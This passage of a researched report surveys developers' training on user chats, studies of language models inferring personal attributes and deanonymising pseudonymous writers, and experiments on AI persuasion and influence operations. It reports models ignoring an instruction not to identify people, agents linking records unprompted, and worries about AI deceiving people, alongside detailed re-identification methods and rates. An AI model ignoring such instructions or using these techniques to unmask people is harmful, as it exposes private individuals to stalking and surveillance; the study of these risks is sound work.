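Developers evidently think that users' conversations are worth having. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Developers revise these terms often, but at the end of 2025 some of the main ones were:

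- **OpenAI** trained on conversations in the consumer versions of ChatGPT unless the user switched this off. It kept chats until the user deleted them, and then normally removed them within 30 days.
- **Anthropic** asked users of its free, Pro and Max plans to choose, with the switch already set to allow training. It kept the conversations of those who allowed it for up to five years, and those of people who refused for 30 days.
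- **Google** used conversations with its Gemini app unless the user turned off activity history. It deleted them after 18 months by default, but kept those that human reviewers had seen for up to three years.
- **Meta** trained on conversations with its assistant, and from 16 December 2025 it also used them to choose posts and advertisements in most countries.

Business customers get different terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all said they would not train on data from their business products unless the customer agreed. Many companies would refuse to buy an assistant that might learn from their contracts and source code.

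This exemption probably removes some of the most useful data. Lawyers at a firm correct an AI assistant's drafts all day, and their corrections are more useful than most of what people type into a free chatbot, but the assistant's developer can't learn from them. In the simple model this lowers *c*, because a developer can win a lot of business users without getting much more training data. Individuals who use a coding agent on a personal plan are an exception, as Anthropic's 2025 terms covered their sessions too.

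Anthropic also provides a rough test of how much conversations matter. Until August 2025, it generally did not train on consumers' chats, except those that users sent as feedback or that its safety systems flagged. One of its models still briefly ranked first in people's comparisons of chatbots in 2024, so a developer could evidently reach the top without this data. The company then changed its policy and accepted some bad publicity, which suggests it expected the data to help.

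### A forecast from 2024

Van Hautte, a co-founder of the software company TechWolf, predicted in *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on* (April 2024) that usage data would soon separate the leading AI companies from the rest. He argued that developers had used up most of the suitable public text and would turn next to users' conversations with AI. Because OpenAI had more than 100 million monthly users, he thought that GPT-5, which was expected that summer, might be the first model to show the effect of so much usage data, and that OpenAI's lead could then widen.

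He also thought Meta might pull ahead by offering its assistant to more than 3 billion daily users of WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Developers without a large consumer product, such as Mistral and Cohere, could lose out, and freely available models would probably never again be as close to the best models.

OpenAI's lead didn't widen. By that November, people preferred its best model to Google's only slightly more than half the time. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a year later than expected. In December 2026, Anthropic had the top model in Raschka's comparison. The best open-weight model was about three months behind, though its developer, Moonshot, has far fewer users than Meta's 3 billion.

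Van Hautte was right that the companies with the most users would stay near the front. OpenAI and Google have, but they also have more money and computing power than almost anyone, so their position is weak evidence that usage data helps. He also cautioned that no company had yet made good use of the loop in AI, and that the improvements to GPT-4 looked gradual.

His main precedent was search, for which he cited testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, blaming Bing's lower quality on a lack of data. Judging by the estimate from Bing's logs, Nadella seems to have overstated the role of data, at least of click data. Microsoft would have had an interest in blaming data, because the alternative explanation was that Google had built a better search engine.

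### What OpenAI's pretraining record shows

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wanted developers to use this measure for shared safety standards. The record is also relevant to the role data has played, although that wasn't its purpose.

The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 50 percent, the loss for the word is −ln(0.5), or 0.69; at 25 percent, it is 1.39. The model's score is the average loss over every token in a test text, and lower is better. OpenAI tested on text from its own code, which it had kept out of training.

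Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

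The slow period is more interesting for the learning loop because hundreds of millions of people started using ChatGPT during it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If OpenAI added users' conversations to its pretraining data, they did little to help its models predict code. That isn't very surprising, since even a million conversations about recipes and job applications contain few clues to how OpenAI's engineers write software.

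OpenAI's products improved a lot over the same period, so the gains must have come mostly from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that reasons step by step. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

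Usage data would be most likely to help in reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from the record whether it did. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The pretraining loss curve would therefore look the same whether OpenAI's models had learned a lot from users' ratings and corrections or from mathematics problems and programming tests that need no users. Raschka says that training on such checkable answers got most of the attention, which makes it the more likely explanation for the gains in reasoning models.

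The acceleration in 2026 might mean that data has started to matter more, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, because the current one can't separate the effect of more computing power from that of better data or methods. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. That would produce a sudden drop without any new kind of data. The test text is also small, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it might have distorted the slow period more than the recent one.

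A separate experiment does suggest that data matters a lot in pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination they could make of yearly training methods and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer datasets cut the computing power needed to do equally well by a factor of about 12, while newer model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

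Patel and Han warn that this may not hold for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text and may do better with more of it. But the data that improved in their experiment was public web text. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later datasets drew on the whole web and were filtered by software to keep the pages that helped most in training. A developer may keep its filtering methods secret, but it can develop them without customers.

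## How much can AI learn about a person from scattered data?

Amodei warned that AI can turn scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anybody's life. Since 2023 researchers have measured how well language models guess facts about people from their online posts, and more recently how often the models can name the people who wrote them. The results support much of his warning for people who have written a lot about themselves in public, but the evidence is weaker for everyone else.

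### From fragments to a profile

Suppose a nurse posts under one pseudonym on a gardening forum and under another on a forum for hospital staff. Both accounts complain about the same flooded vegetable plot, so anyone linking the records would guess that one person runs both. They might then work out her home town from the bus she takes to work (attribute inference) and her name, perhaps from a hospital newsletter congratulating her on a prize pumpkin (deanonymisation). Finally, a model could condense ten years of her posts into a one-page summary.

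Each of these facts rules out many of the remaining candidates, though none identifies her by itself. Of the 340 million people in the United States, perhaps 1 million live in her city, and half of those are women. Suppose one person in 100 is a nurse, one in 100 rents a garden plot, and one in 100 has a Portuguese mother. That leaves 0.5 people on average, so she is probably the only one. This calculation assumes the facts are unrelated, but most nurses are women, so those two facts together narrow the search less than calculated here.

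Researchers knew long before language models that scattered data can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, sex and date of birth single out 87 percent of Americans. It also cites Narayanan and Shmatikov, who matched supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to public IMDb profiles.

Those methods needed tidy tables of data or hours of an investigator's time. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tried the Netflix problem again with AI agents. In the version with the least information about each person, the agents identified 79.2 percent of people, compared with 56.0 percent for a classical matching method. The agents also sometimes linked people's records during harmless tasks, without being asked to identify anyone. But the bigger change is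 probably that a model can work from ordinary prose.

### Guessing facts that people did not state

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave the first broad demonstration that language models can infer personal details from people's online comments. The researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled by hand what they could of each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then asked nine language models to guess the same facts. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 deduced that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

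GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three did 95.2 percent of the time. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and worst on income (62.5 percent). The researchers had spent about 112 hours on the labels, or 13 minutes per profile. They estimate that a model does this work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost.

The researchers had no independent record of who these people were, so they scored the models against their own reading of the comments. They counted only the labels they were reasonably sure of, which came to 1,066, or about two per profile out of a possible eight. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could largely replace a careful human reader on facts that such a reader could work out, but not that it could fill in all eight facts for any given person. Even with 85 percent accuracy on each fact and independent errors, it would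 get all eight right for only about 27 percent of people.

Later systems list far more facts. The agents in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user. Lermen and colleagues give the system's accuracy as 85 to 92 percent. At that rate, an average profile would contain about 7 to 13 mistakes, with nothing to show the reader which attributes are wrong.

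### Putting names to accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. A model first removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and the agent then received a description of each user. It named 226 of them correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, a small expense for a stalker with one target. Trying a million accounts would cost $1–4 million, which a government could easily afford.

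But people who link their forum account to their CV aren't trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

They also ran larger tests with a fixed set of candidates instead of the open web. In one, a system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to 987 LinkedIn profiles. When the researchers tuned it so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it found 45.1 percent of the accounts. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1 percent, but it is a weak baseline because the method was designed for film ratings, not lists of employers, cities and programming languages. A simpler AI search, which looked for similar profiles without reasoning about them, is a more useful comparison. It found 4.4 percent.

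Adding more candidates made the task only slightly harder. With one answer in ten allowed to be wrong, the system found 68.3 percent of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent among 89,000, a loss of about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to roughly 45 percent among a million candidates and 27 percent among 100 million, though 100 million is far more than they tested.

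The amount of text mattered more. In another test, the researchers split the posts of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two halves, one from a general film forum and one from specialised film forums. The system had to match the halves using only the films each user had discussed. When one in ten of its answers was wrong, it matched 3.1 percent of the users whose halves had a single film in common and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more. Nearly half of the users had only one film in common, so the system matched 8.5 percent overall.

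### People who expected anonymity

In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. These interviews are a better test of whether AI can identify people than posts by forum users who link to their own CVs. Lermen and colleagues used an AI agent to try to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and judged that it correctly named nine.

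Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4 percent. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53. Only the participants could confirm these matches, and the searches may have missed others. Still, 3 or 4 percent is far below 67 percent. Unlike most scientists who describe an unusual project, an office manager who describes her spreadsheets has not published that work under her own name.

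Wen and Li wanted a test with known answers, so they had a model write 822 fictional interviews using facts about real people. These people had all introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for answering strangers' questions and linked to pages about themselves. The researchers tried 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five identified 47 to 48 percent of the people, and two of those five used open-weight models. Three open-weight models still identified 15 to 28 percent without web search, using what they had learned in training.

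The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to whether their answers were correct. For the six strongest combinations, only 18 to 45 percent of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 percent of those marked high confidence. Someone trying to identify people in bulk could therefore discard the less confident answers and keep a fairly reliable list.

### Whether removing names helps

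Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their dataset through a commercial tool that removes places, names, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring the commenters' locations fell from about 86 percent to 55 percent. The tool worked best when people had stated the fact outright, and did little when the clue was a regional phrase like "hook turn".

Masking names is less effective against newer models. Wen and Li masked the names in 143 of their imaginary interviews, in each of which at least one model had identified the person. The models' average success rate fell from 75.1 to 62.0 percent, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model, still identified 85.3 percent of the people. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34.2 percent. Some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

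An instruction not to identify anyone lowered the average further, to 21.6 percent, but some models ignored it. In 37 percent of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the instruction out.

Li and colleagues tested several defences on their 53 real interviews, using three models to attack each version. They also measured how much of the information useful to researchers remained.

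| Defence | People identified, of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software masks names | 26–40 | 96% |
| A model rewrites the interview, with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| A model finds identifying details and rewrites only those passages | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Software replaces words at random, at the strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

Careful rewriting works much better than masking names, but it loses about a quarter of the useful information. It may not work for long, because a publisher can't take back an interview once people have copied it, and a better model next year may find clues that current models miss.

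Rewriting may help even less when someone talks to a chatbot. Some services hide a user's identity from the company that runs the model, but the company still sees the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), several rewriting tools had a negligible effect on whether the company could work out who wrote the text.

### What an assistant holds about its user

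The developer of an assistant with memory usually doesn't have to work out who a user is or piece together facts about them, because the user has an account and has volunteered most of the information. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to print the summary it kept of his past conversations. Bruce Schneier quoted the summary at length on his blog, Schneier on Security.

The summary placed Willison in Half Moon Bay, California, and described him as a birdwatcher who especially liked pelicans. It recorded that he had tried prickly pear syrup in cocktails and tended to double-check figures. It also listed the age of his account (237 weeks), his phone type and the number of his recent messages rated "bad interaction quality". One entry was impossible, listing him as active on two of the last one days. Willison was struck by the detail, especially since he used Claude more than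 ChatGPT.

This required very little clever inference. OpenAI already had the conversations, but without AI, somebody would have had to read them all to write such a summary. Willison wondered whether any earlier consumer product could produce such a readable profile of its users, and Schneier expects a new world of "intimate surveillance". The summary presumably also made ChatGPT more useful to Willison, which gives people a reason to leave the feature on.

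A chatbot could also try to draw out facts that its user wants to keep private. Staab and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4 play both the chatbot and 20 invented users, who were told not to reveal their age, their sex or where they lived. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed these correctly 59.2 percent of the time. Simulated users are weak evidence about real people, who might get suspicious or be far more talkative.

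### Customer records

Companies had detailed files on their customers before they had language models. Friess (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing What Companies Know About Their Customers*, a TIME article, that AI is making this data more valuable to them. Callie Schroeder of EPIC, a privacy group, told TIME that processing so much data used to require a lot of staff, time and a system for sorting it, and that AI largely removes these obstacles. Privacy advocates make the same argument about labour when they discuss governments.

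Retailers can use personal data to set prices. In an interview in PBS's *How online retailers are using AI to adjust prices*, Jay Stanley of the ACLU discussed "surveillance pricing", in which a retailer may charge people differently according to their age, sex, location or browsing history. Companies also use data to change which products customers see, according to the think tank president Lindsay Owens, interviewed in *How personal data is being used to control what customers see* (Aslam, Rose and Levitt, 2026).

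It's hard to tell how much any of this costs people. The New Republic's *AI Isn’t Just Spying on You. It’s Tricking You Into Spending More* cites an estimate that hidden price differences on the grocery app Instacart could cost some customers up to $1,200 a year. But price differences don't prove that a company used personal profiles, since random price tests also produce them. Most of these warnings come from campaigners, who have little access to the companies' systems and can't check how accurate the profiles are.

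Even a crude profile of a person can matter. In 2024 Texas sued General Motors, alleging that it sold records of people's driving to companies that used the records to produce driving scores for insurers. Calculating such a score doesn't require a language model, and a driver with a bad score may pay more for insurance even if the score is unfair.

### What has gone wrong so far

In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined 321 incidents between 2012 and 2023 in which AI products put people's privacy at risk. Surveillance played a part in 150 of them, or 47 percent. The researchers judged that AI made the surveillance worse in 134 of these cases and made no real difference in the other 16. They found no case in which AI created a new kind of surveillance.

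Most of the 134 cases involved cameras, microphones, phones and other devices that collect data from people's surroundings. Identification, such as recognising a face, played a part in 124 of the 321 incidents. Only 49, or 15 percent, involved combining pieces of data to infer something new about a person, which is what Amodei's warning describes. (One incident could fall into several categories.)

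This may understate the problem. The incidents come from a database curated by journalists, who can notice a camera in a shop more easily than a profile on a company's computer. The data also ends in August 2023, when AI agents that could search the web were new and not yet very capable. The 47 percent is a share of reported incidents, so it doesn't measure how often AI products invade people's privacy.

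One of the 49 cases was a start-up that scanned thousands of social media posts to rate how likely a prospective babysitter was to bully children or abuse drugs. A babysitter with a wrong rating could lose the job without finding out why.

### The objection from error

Sceptics can reply that a system with even a small error rate is nearly useless for finding rare people in a large population. Suppose a government is looking for 1,000 people who are planning violence among 340 million. Its software correctly flags 99 percent of the planners and correctly clears 99 percent of everyone else. Then it produces

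1,000 × 0.99 = 990 people correctly flagged

339,999,000 × 0.01 ≈ 3.4 million people wrongly flagged

Only about one flagged person in 3,400 is planning anything. For half the flags to be right, the software could flag only about three in every million innocent people.

Several tests in a row would help if their errors were independent. After three such tests with the same accuracy, the government would be left with 970 of the planners and only about 340 innocent people. But if all three tests use the same posts and the first wrongly flags a novelist, the other two probably will too.

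Deanonymisation has the same problem. In the main tests by Lermen and colleagues, every person had a matching account among the candidates, but in reality most people might not. The researchers therefore estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find 9 percent of the matches, and 90 percent of its answers would be correct.

The researchers had too little evidence for that conclusion. It requires the system to give a wrong name for only about one in a million people without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such people. Even with no errors in 5,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000. In that case, fewer than 2 percent of the system's answers would be correct. They do note that such estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

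The objection is a good reason to doubt that mass screening would catch criminals efficiently, but the 3.4 million people wrongly flagged might still miss a flight, lose a visa or get a visit from the police. AI can also single out the wrong person. In Wen and Li's tests, when a model answered wrongly even though the right person had appeared in its search results, it named someone else 82 percent of the time.

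A government that wants to intimidate people may not care about accuracy. If it sent a warning letter to a random 1 percent of the population, someone with 150 acquaintances would know one or two recipients on average. Many people would probably become more careful about what they wrote, including those who had never planned to act against the government.

The calculation also matters much less when someone starts with a known person. A police officer who wants to know a particular journalist's habits, friends and opinions doesn't have to search through 340 million people. If a model answers ten questions about her, each with 99 percent accuracy, the officer should expect one mistake in every ten profiles, and can check the important answers against other records, such as location data bought from a broker. Finding the journalist's anonymous account is harder because she may not have one.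 But a stalker or former partner who already knows that she posts on a certain forum faces much less uncertainty, and can spend an evening checking a few wrong guesses.

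## Does knowing more about people make AI more persuasive?

An accurate profile of someone doesn't necessarily help change that person's mind, but some AI safety writers think people become much easier to manipulate when they lose their privacy. They argue that a manipulator needs a good model of its target to predict how the target will react to different messages and pick the one that works best. Every message, search and purchase that a company stores could make such a model more accurate. These writers worry about companies and governments, and also about future AI systems that might deceive people for their own purposes.

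One writer gave Cambridge Analytica as an example. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports that this political consultancy used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. Critics replied that the data was far too crude to have had much effect, and that the company had exaggerated its influence to attract clients. The writer accepted this and withdrew the example.

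Others doubted that keeping one's own data private would help. Most people resemble many others, so a manipulator can learn what works on someone from similar people who don't mind sharing their data. And someone who has posted online for 15 years has probably already revealed most of what a manipulator could learn from their next post. But both objections rest on the assumption that data makes manipulation more effective, which researchers have since tested.

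### Debates with and without personal information

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

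When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 percent higher than when they debated a human without it. If a human opponent had a 50 percent chance of success, GPT-4 would have about a 64 percent chance.

This figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, a study from October 2026, cites it as the gain from personalisation alone. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalisation. The odds were 48.7 percent higher with the data, equivalent to going from a 50 percent chance to about 60. But each group had only 150 debates, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 69 percent. Salvi and colleagues first reported the difference as statistically significant,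 then found a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) says they cannot conclude from this comparison that personal data helped GPT-4.

Human debaters did slightly worse when they had the data, though that could also be chance.

### One message written for one reader

In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues, including sanctions on China and support for NATO. Some messages used one to nine facts about the participant, such as their age or party, some used false facts, and the rest used none.

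Compared with a control group, the generic messages moved people's support by 6.20 percentage points on average and the tailored ones by 4.83. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that tailoring helped. More data didn't clearly help either, since each additional fact added only 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same argument on an issue may work best for nearly everybody. GPT-4 may also have relied on stereotypes. For example, a message that assumes a 25-year-old Democrat is worried about student debt might annoy one who never went to university. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that a null result from one model, prompted one way, doesn't show that personalisation can't work.

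Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. They ran experiments on immigration, with 1,862 people, and on teachers' political views in the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 sent each person a generic message or a tailored one, or held one of two kinds of conversation with them. All four approaches moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect a 2-point difference between approaches, but not a much smaller one.

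The researchers also had a model summarise the main argument GPT-4 made to each person. The summaries were much the same whether or not GPT-4 had tailored the message, so tailoring seems to have changed the presentation more than the argument. That may partly explain why it made so little difference.

### Personal data compared with other ways to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, which could detect smaller effects. In these, 76,977 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the person, then measured how far opinions moved on a 0-to-100 scale.

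| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having an open-weight model use a reward model trained on people's reactions | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.94–3.60 |

The effect of personal data is probably real, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64 points. The researchers tried putting the person's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, fine-tuning models on conversations labelled with personal details, and training a reward model that took those details into account. None of these three methods added more than 1 point.

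With only a basic instruction to be persuasive, the models moved opinions by 8.34 points, so an extra 0.43 points is an improvement of about 5 percent. A campaign could achieve the same total effect by getting 5 percent more people to start a conversation. Tailoring costs almost nothing once a campaign has the data, so it may still be worth doing, but the data gives its holder little advantage over a rival with a good generic chatbot.

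### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the result from Salvi and colleagues is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect, a small one or a large one. Pooling many studies would help, but there have been few to pool. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one that explicitly used personalisation.

How much a profile helps probably also depends on the length of the exchange. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little space, the choice of argument matters more, and information about the listener could improve it. In a longer conversation, the model can try ten arguments and see which one gets a response. The listener may also say what bothers them about the proposal, which is more useful than their age or education. A longer conversation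 may therefore provide most of the benefit of a profile.

Studies also differ in what they compare tailored messages with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' study, tailored messages about NATO moved opinion by 5.62 points, compared with 0.96 for messages tailored to false facts about the reader and 8.37 for generic messages. Personalisation therefore looks very effective when compared with false tailoring, but counterproductive when compared with generic messages.

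Donation appeals show a similar problem. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short fundraising posts and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some posts were tailored to the person's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were tailored to a different kind of person, and some were generic. In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts written for the wrong kind of person did worse. In the second, with 642, personalisation helped. It's hard to know whether either result would hold for donations larger than a few cents.

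Some of the more favourable evidence concerns how persuasive people think a message is. In a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, described in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT matched messages to people's personality or political ideology. People rated these messages as more persuasive than generic ones and were willing to pay or donate more. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) points out that rating a message highly is different from changing one's views, and that large studies have found little benefit from microtargeting over strong generic prompts.

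All these profiles contain much less than a company can learn about someone from years of conversations. Akbulut and colleagues came somewhat closer by having 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot either knew nothing about them, remembered their earlier conversations or had a summary of their answers to a long personal questionnaire. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot and their view of its competence changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. The study lasted only five days and didn't test whether the chatbot could change anyone's political views.

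Average effects are also a poor guide to how much personal information helps someone deceive a single victim. A fraudster who knows that a woman's son is travelling in Peru can invent a much more convincing emergency than one who knows only that she is 60. Experiments on political opinions don't test this kind of deception, in which one private fact may account for most of what makes the lie convincing.

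### Choosing whom to persuade

Personal data can also help a campaign decide whom to contact, even if everyone gets the same message. Choosing whom to contact may matter more when the aim is to get people to act.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions or donate money. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models and instructions that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Studies of how personalisation affects opinions may therefore be a poor guide to how it affects behaviour.

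The effect on opinions came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the effect on behaviour came mostly from people who already did. A campaign that wants signatures would therefore benefit from knowing who its supporters are. Suppose it has 10,000 conversations, each of which raises the chance of signing by 20 percentage points for a supporter and 5 for anyone else. If half the people it contacts are supporters, it gains 1,250 signatures. If its data lets it contact only supporters, it gains 2,000 with the same message.

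Campaigns used voter lists and past donations this way long before language models existed. AI may help them use what people have written online to find supporters who never joined or donated.

### Learning from everyone's reactions

A persuader can also use data to learn what works on people in general. This resembles the learning loop, because people's reactions to one version of the system help train the next.

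For *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations in which a model tried to change people's minds, and used them to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger version of GPT-4o.

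The reward model worked without personal profiles, and its average gain for open-weight models was more than five times the gain from personal data. But models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points from it. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from.

This method also doesn't require a large company's data. If participants were paid $5 per conversation, collecting all 56,283 conversations would cost about $280,000, which many campaigns could afford. A large platform might have a bigger advantage in selling products than in changing political views, because it can see immediately whether someone buys a pair of shoes but usually has to ask whether they have changed their mind about immigration.

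The forum essay *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* predicts far larger gains from this kind of data. It argues that platforms can run automated experiments on billions of hours of behaviour, including tiny differences in how people scroll, until they find techniques that work on almost anyone. It also says that manipulation is becoming ten times more effective every four years, but gives no measurements. The published gains are only 1 to 3 points, but outside researchers can't repeat their tests with a platform's private data, so they can't rule out that platforms have found something stronger. One commenter thought the essay overestimated what manipulators need, because AI could do great harm with techniques that demagogues and cult leaders have used for a century.

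Recent models can persuade people without unusual techniques. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The advantage seems to have come from how much information the AI provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

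Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A company whose assistant talks to people every day could repeat its arguments, while an outside campaign might struggle to get a second conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that AI developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer could do this without knowing much about its users, as long as they keep using its model.

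### Three influence operations

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that claims to have worked for Chinese military and intelligence institutions. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes a system that collects people's social media data, builds profiles of them, then engages them through AI personas that adapt to each target. According to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company privately claimed it could use this technology to reshape public opinion on behalf of the Chinese government.

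GoLaxy had evidently collected some of the data. According to The Record, the documents listed files on 2,000 American public figures, at least 117 Republican members of Congress and thousands of right-wing influencers. Defense One (2025) reports that the researchers found the company had run influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but that nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls GoLaxy.

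A file on a member of Congress doesn't show that GoLaxy sent that person anything, or that a tailored message would have worked. Goldstein told Vanderbilt University (2025) that tailoring messages to individuals on this scale was new. GoLaxy's ambitions may be new, but its claims about its own product are weak evidence that it works, just as Cambridge Analytica's were.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two operations that relied on more familiar methods, a Russian one it calls "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it calls "Bogus Bylines". Both aimed to spread geopolitical messages through sources that looked independent. The Russian operators used a think tank as a front and created fakes. The Iranian operators planted articles under the names of false journalists and posted comments in bulk.

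A planted article shows that the operators got something published, but not how many readers believed it. Operators also don't need a profile of each reader to set up a false think tank or invent a journalist. AI can make such campaigns easier to run just by producing text.

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns change public opinion.

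### Influence without an argument

A platform can change what people do without persuading them of anything. If a video site stops recommending a channel, many viewers will watch something else and never know that the site made a choice.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this ability. A company's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by any action open to it:

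*P* = max over actions *f* of the average distance between *z*(*u*) and *z_f*(*u*)

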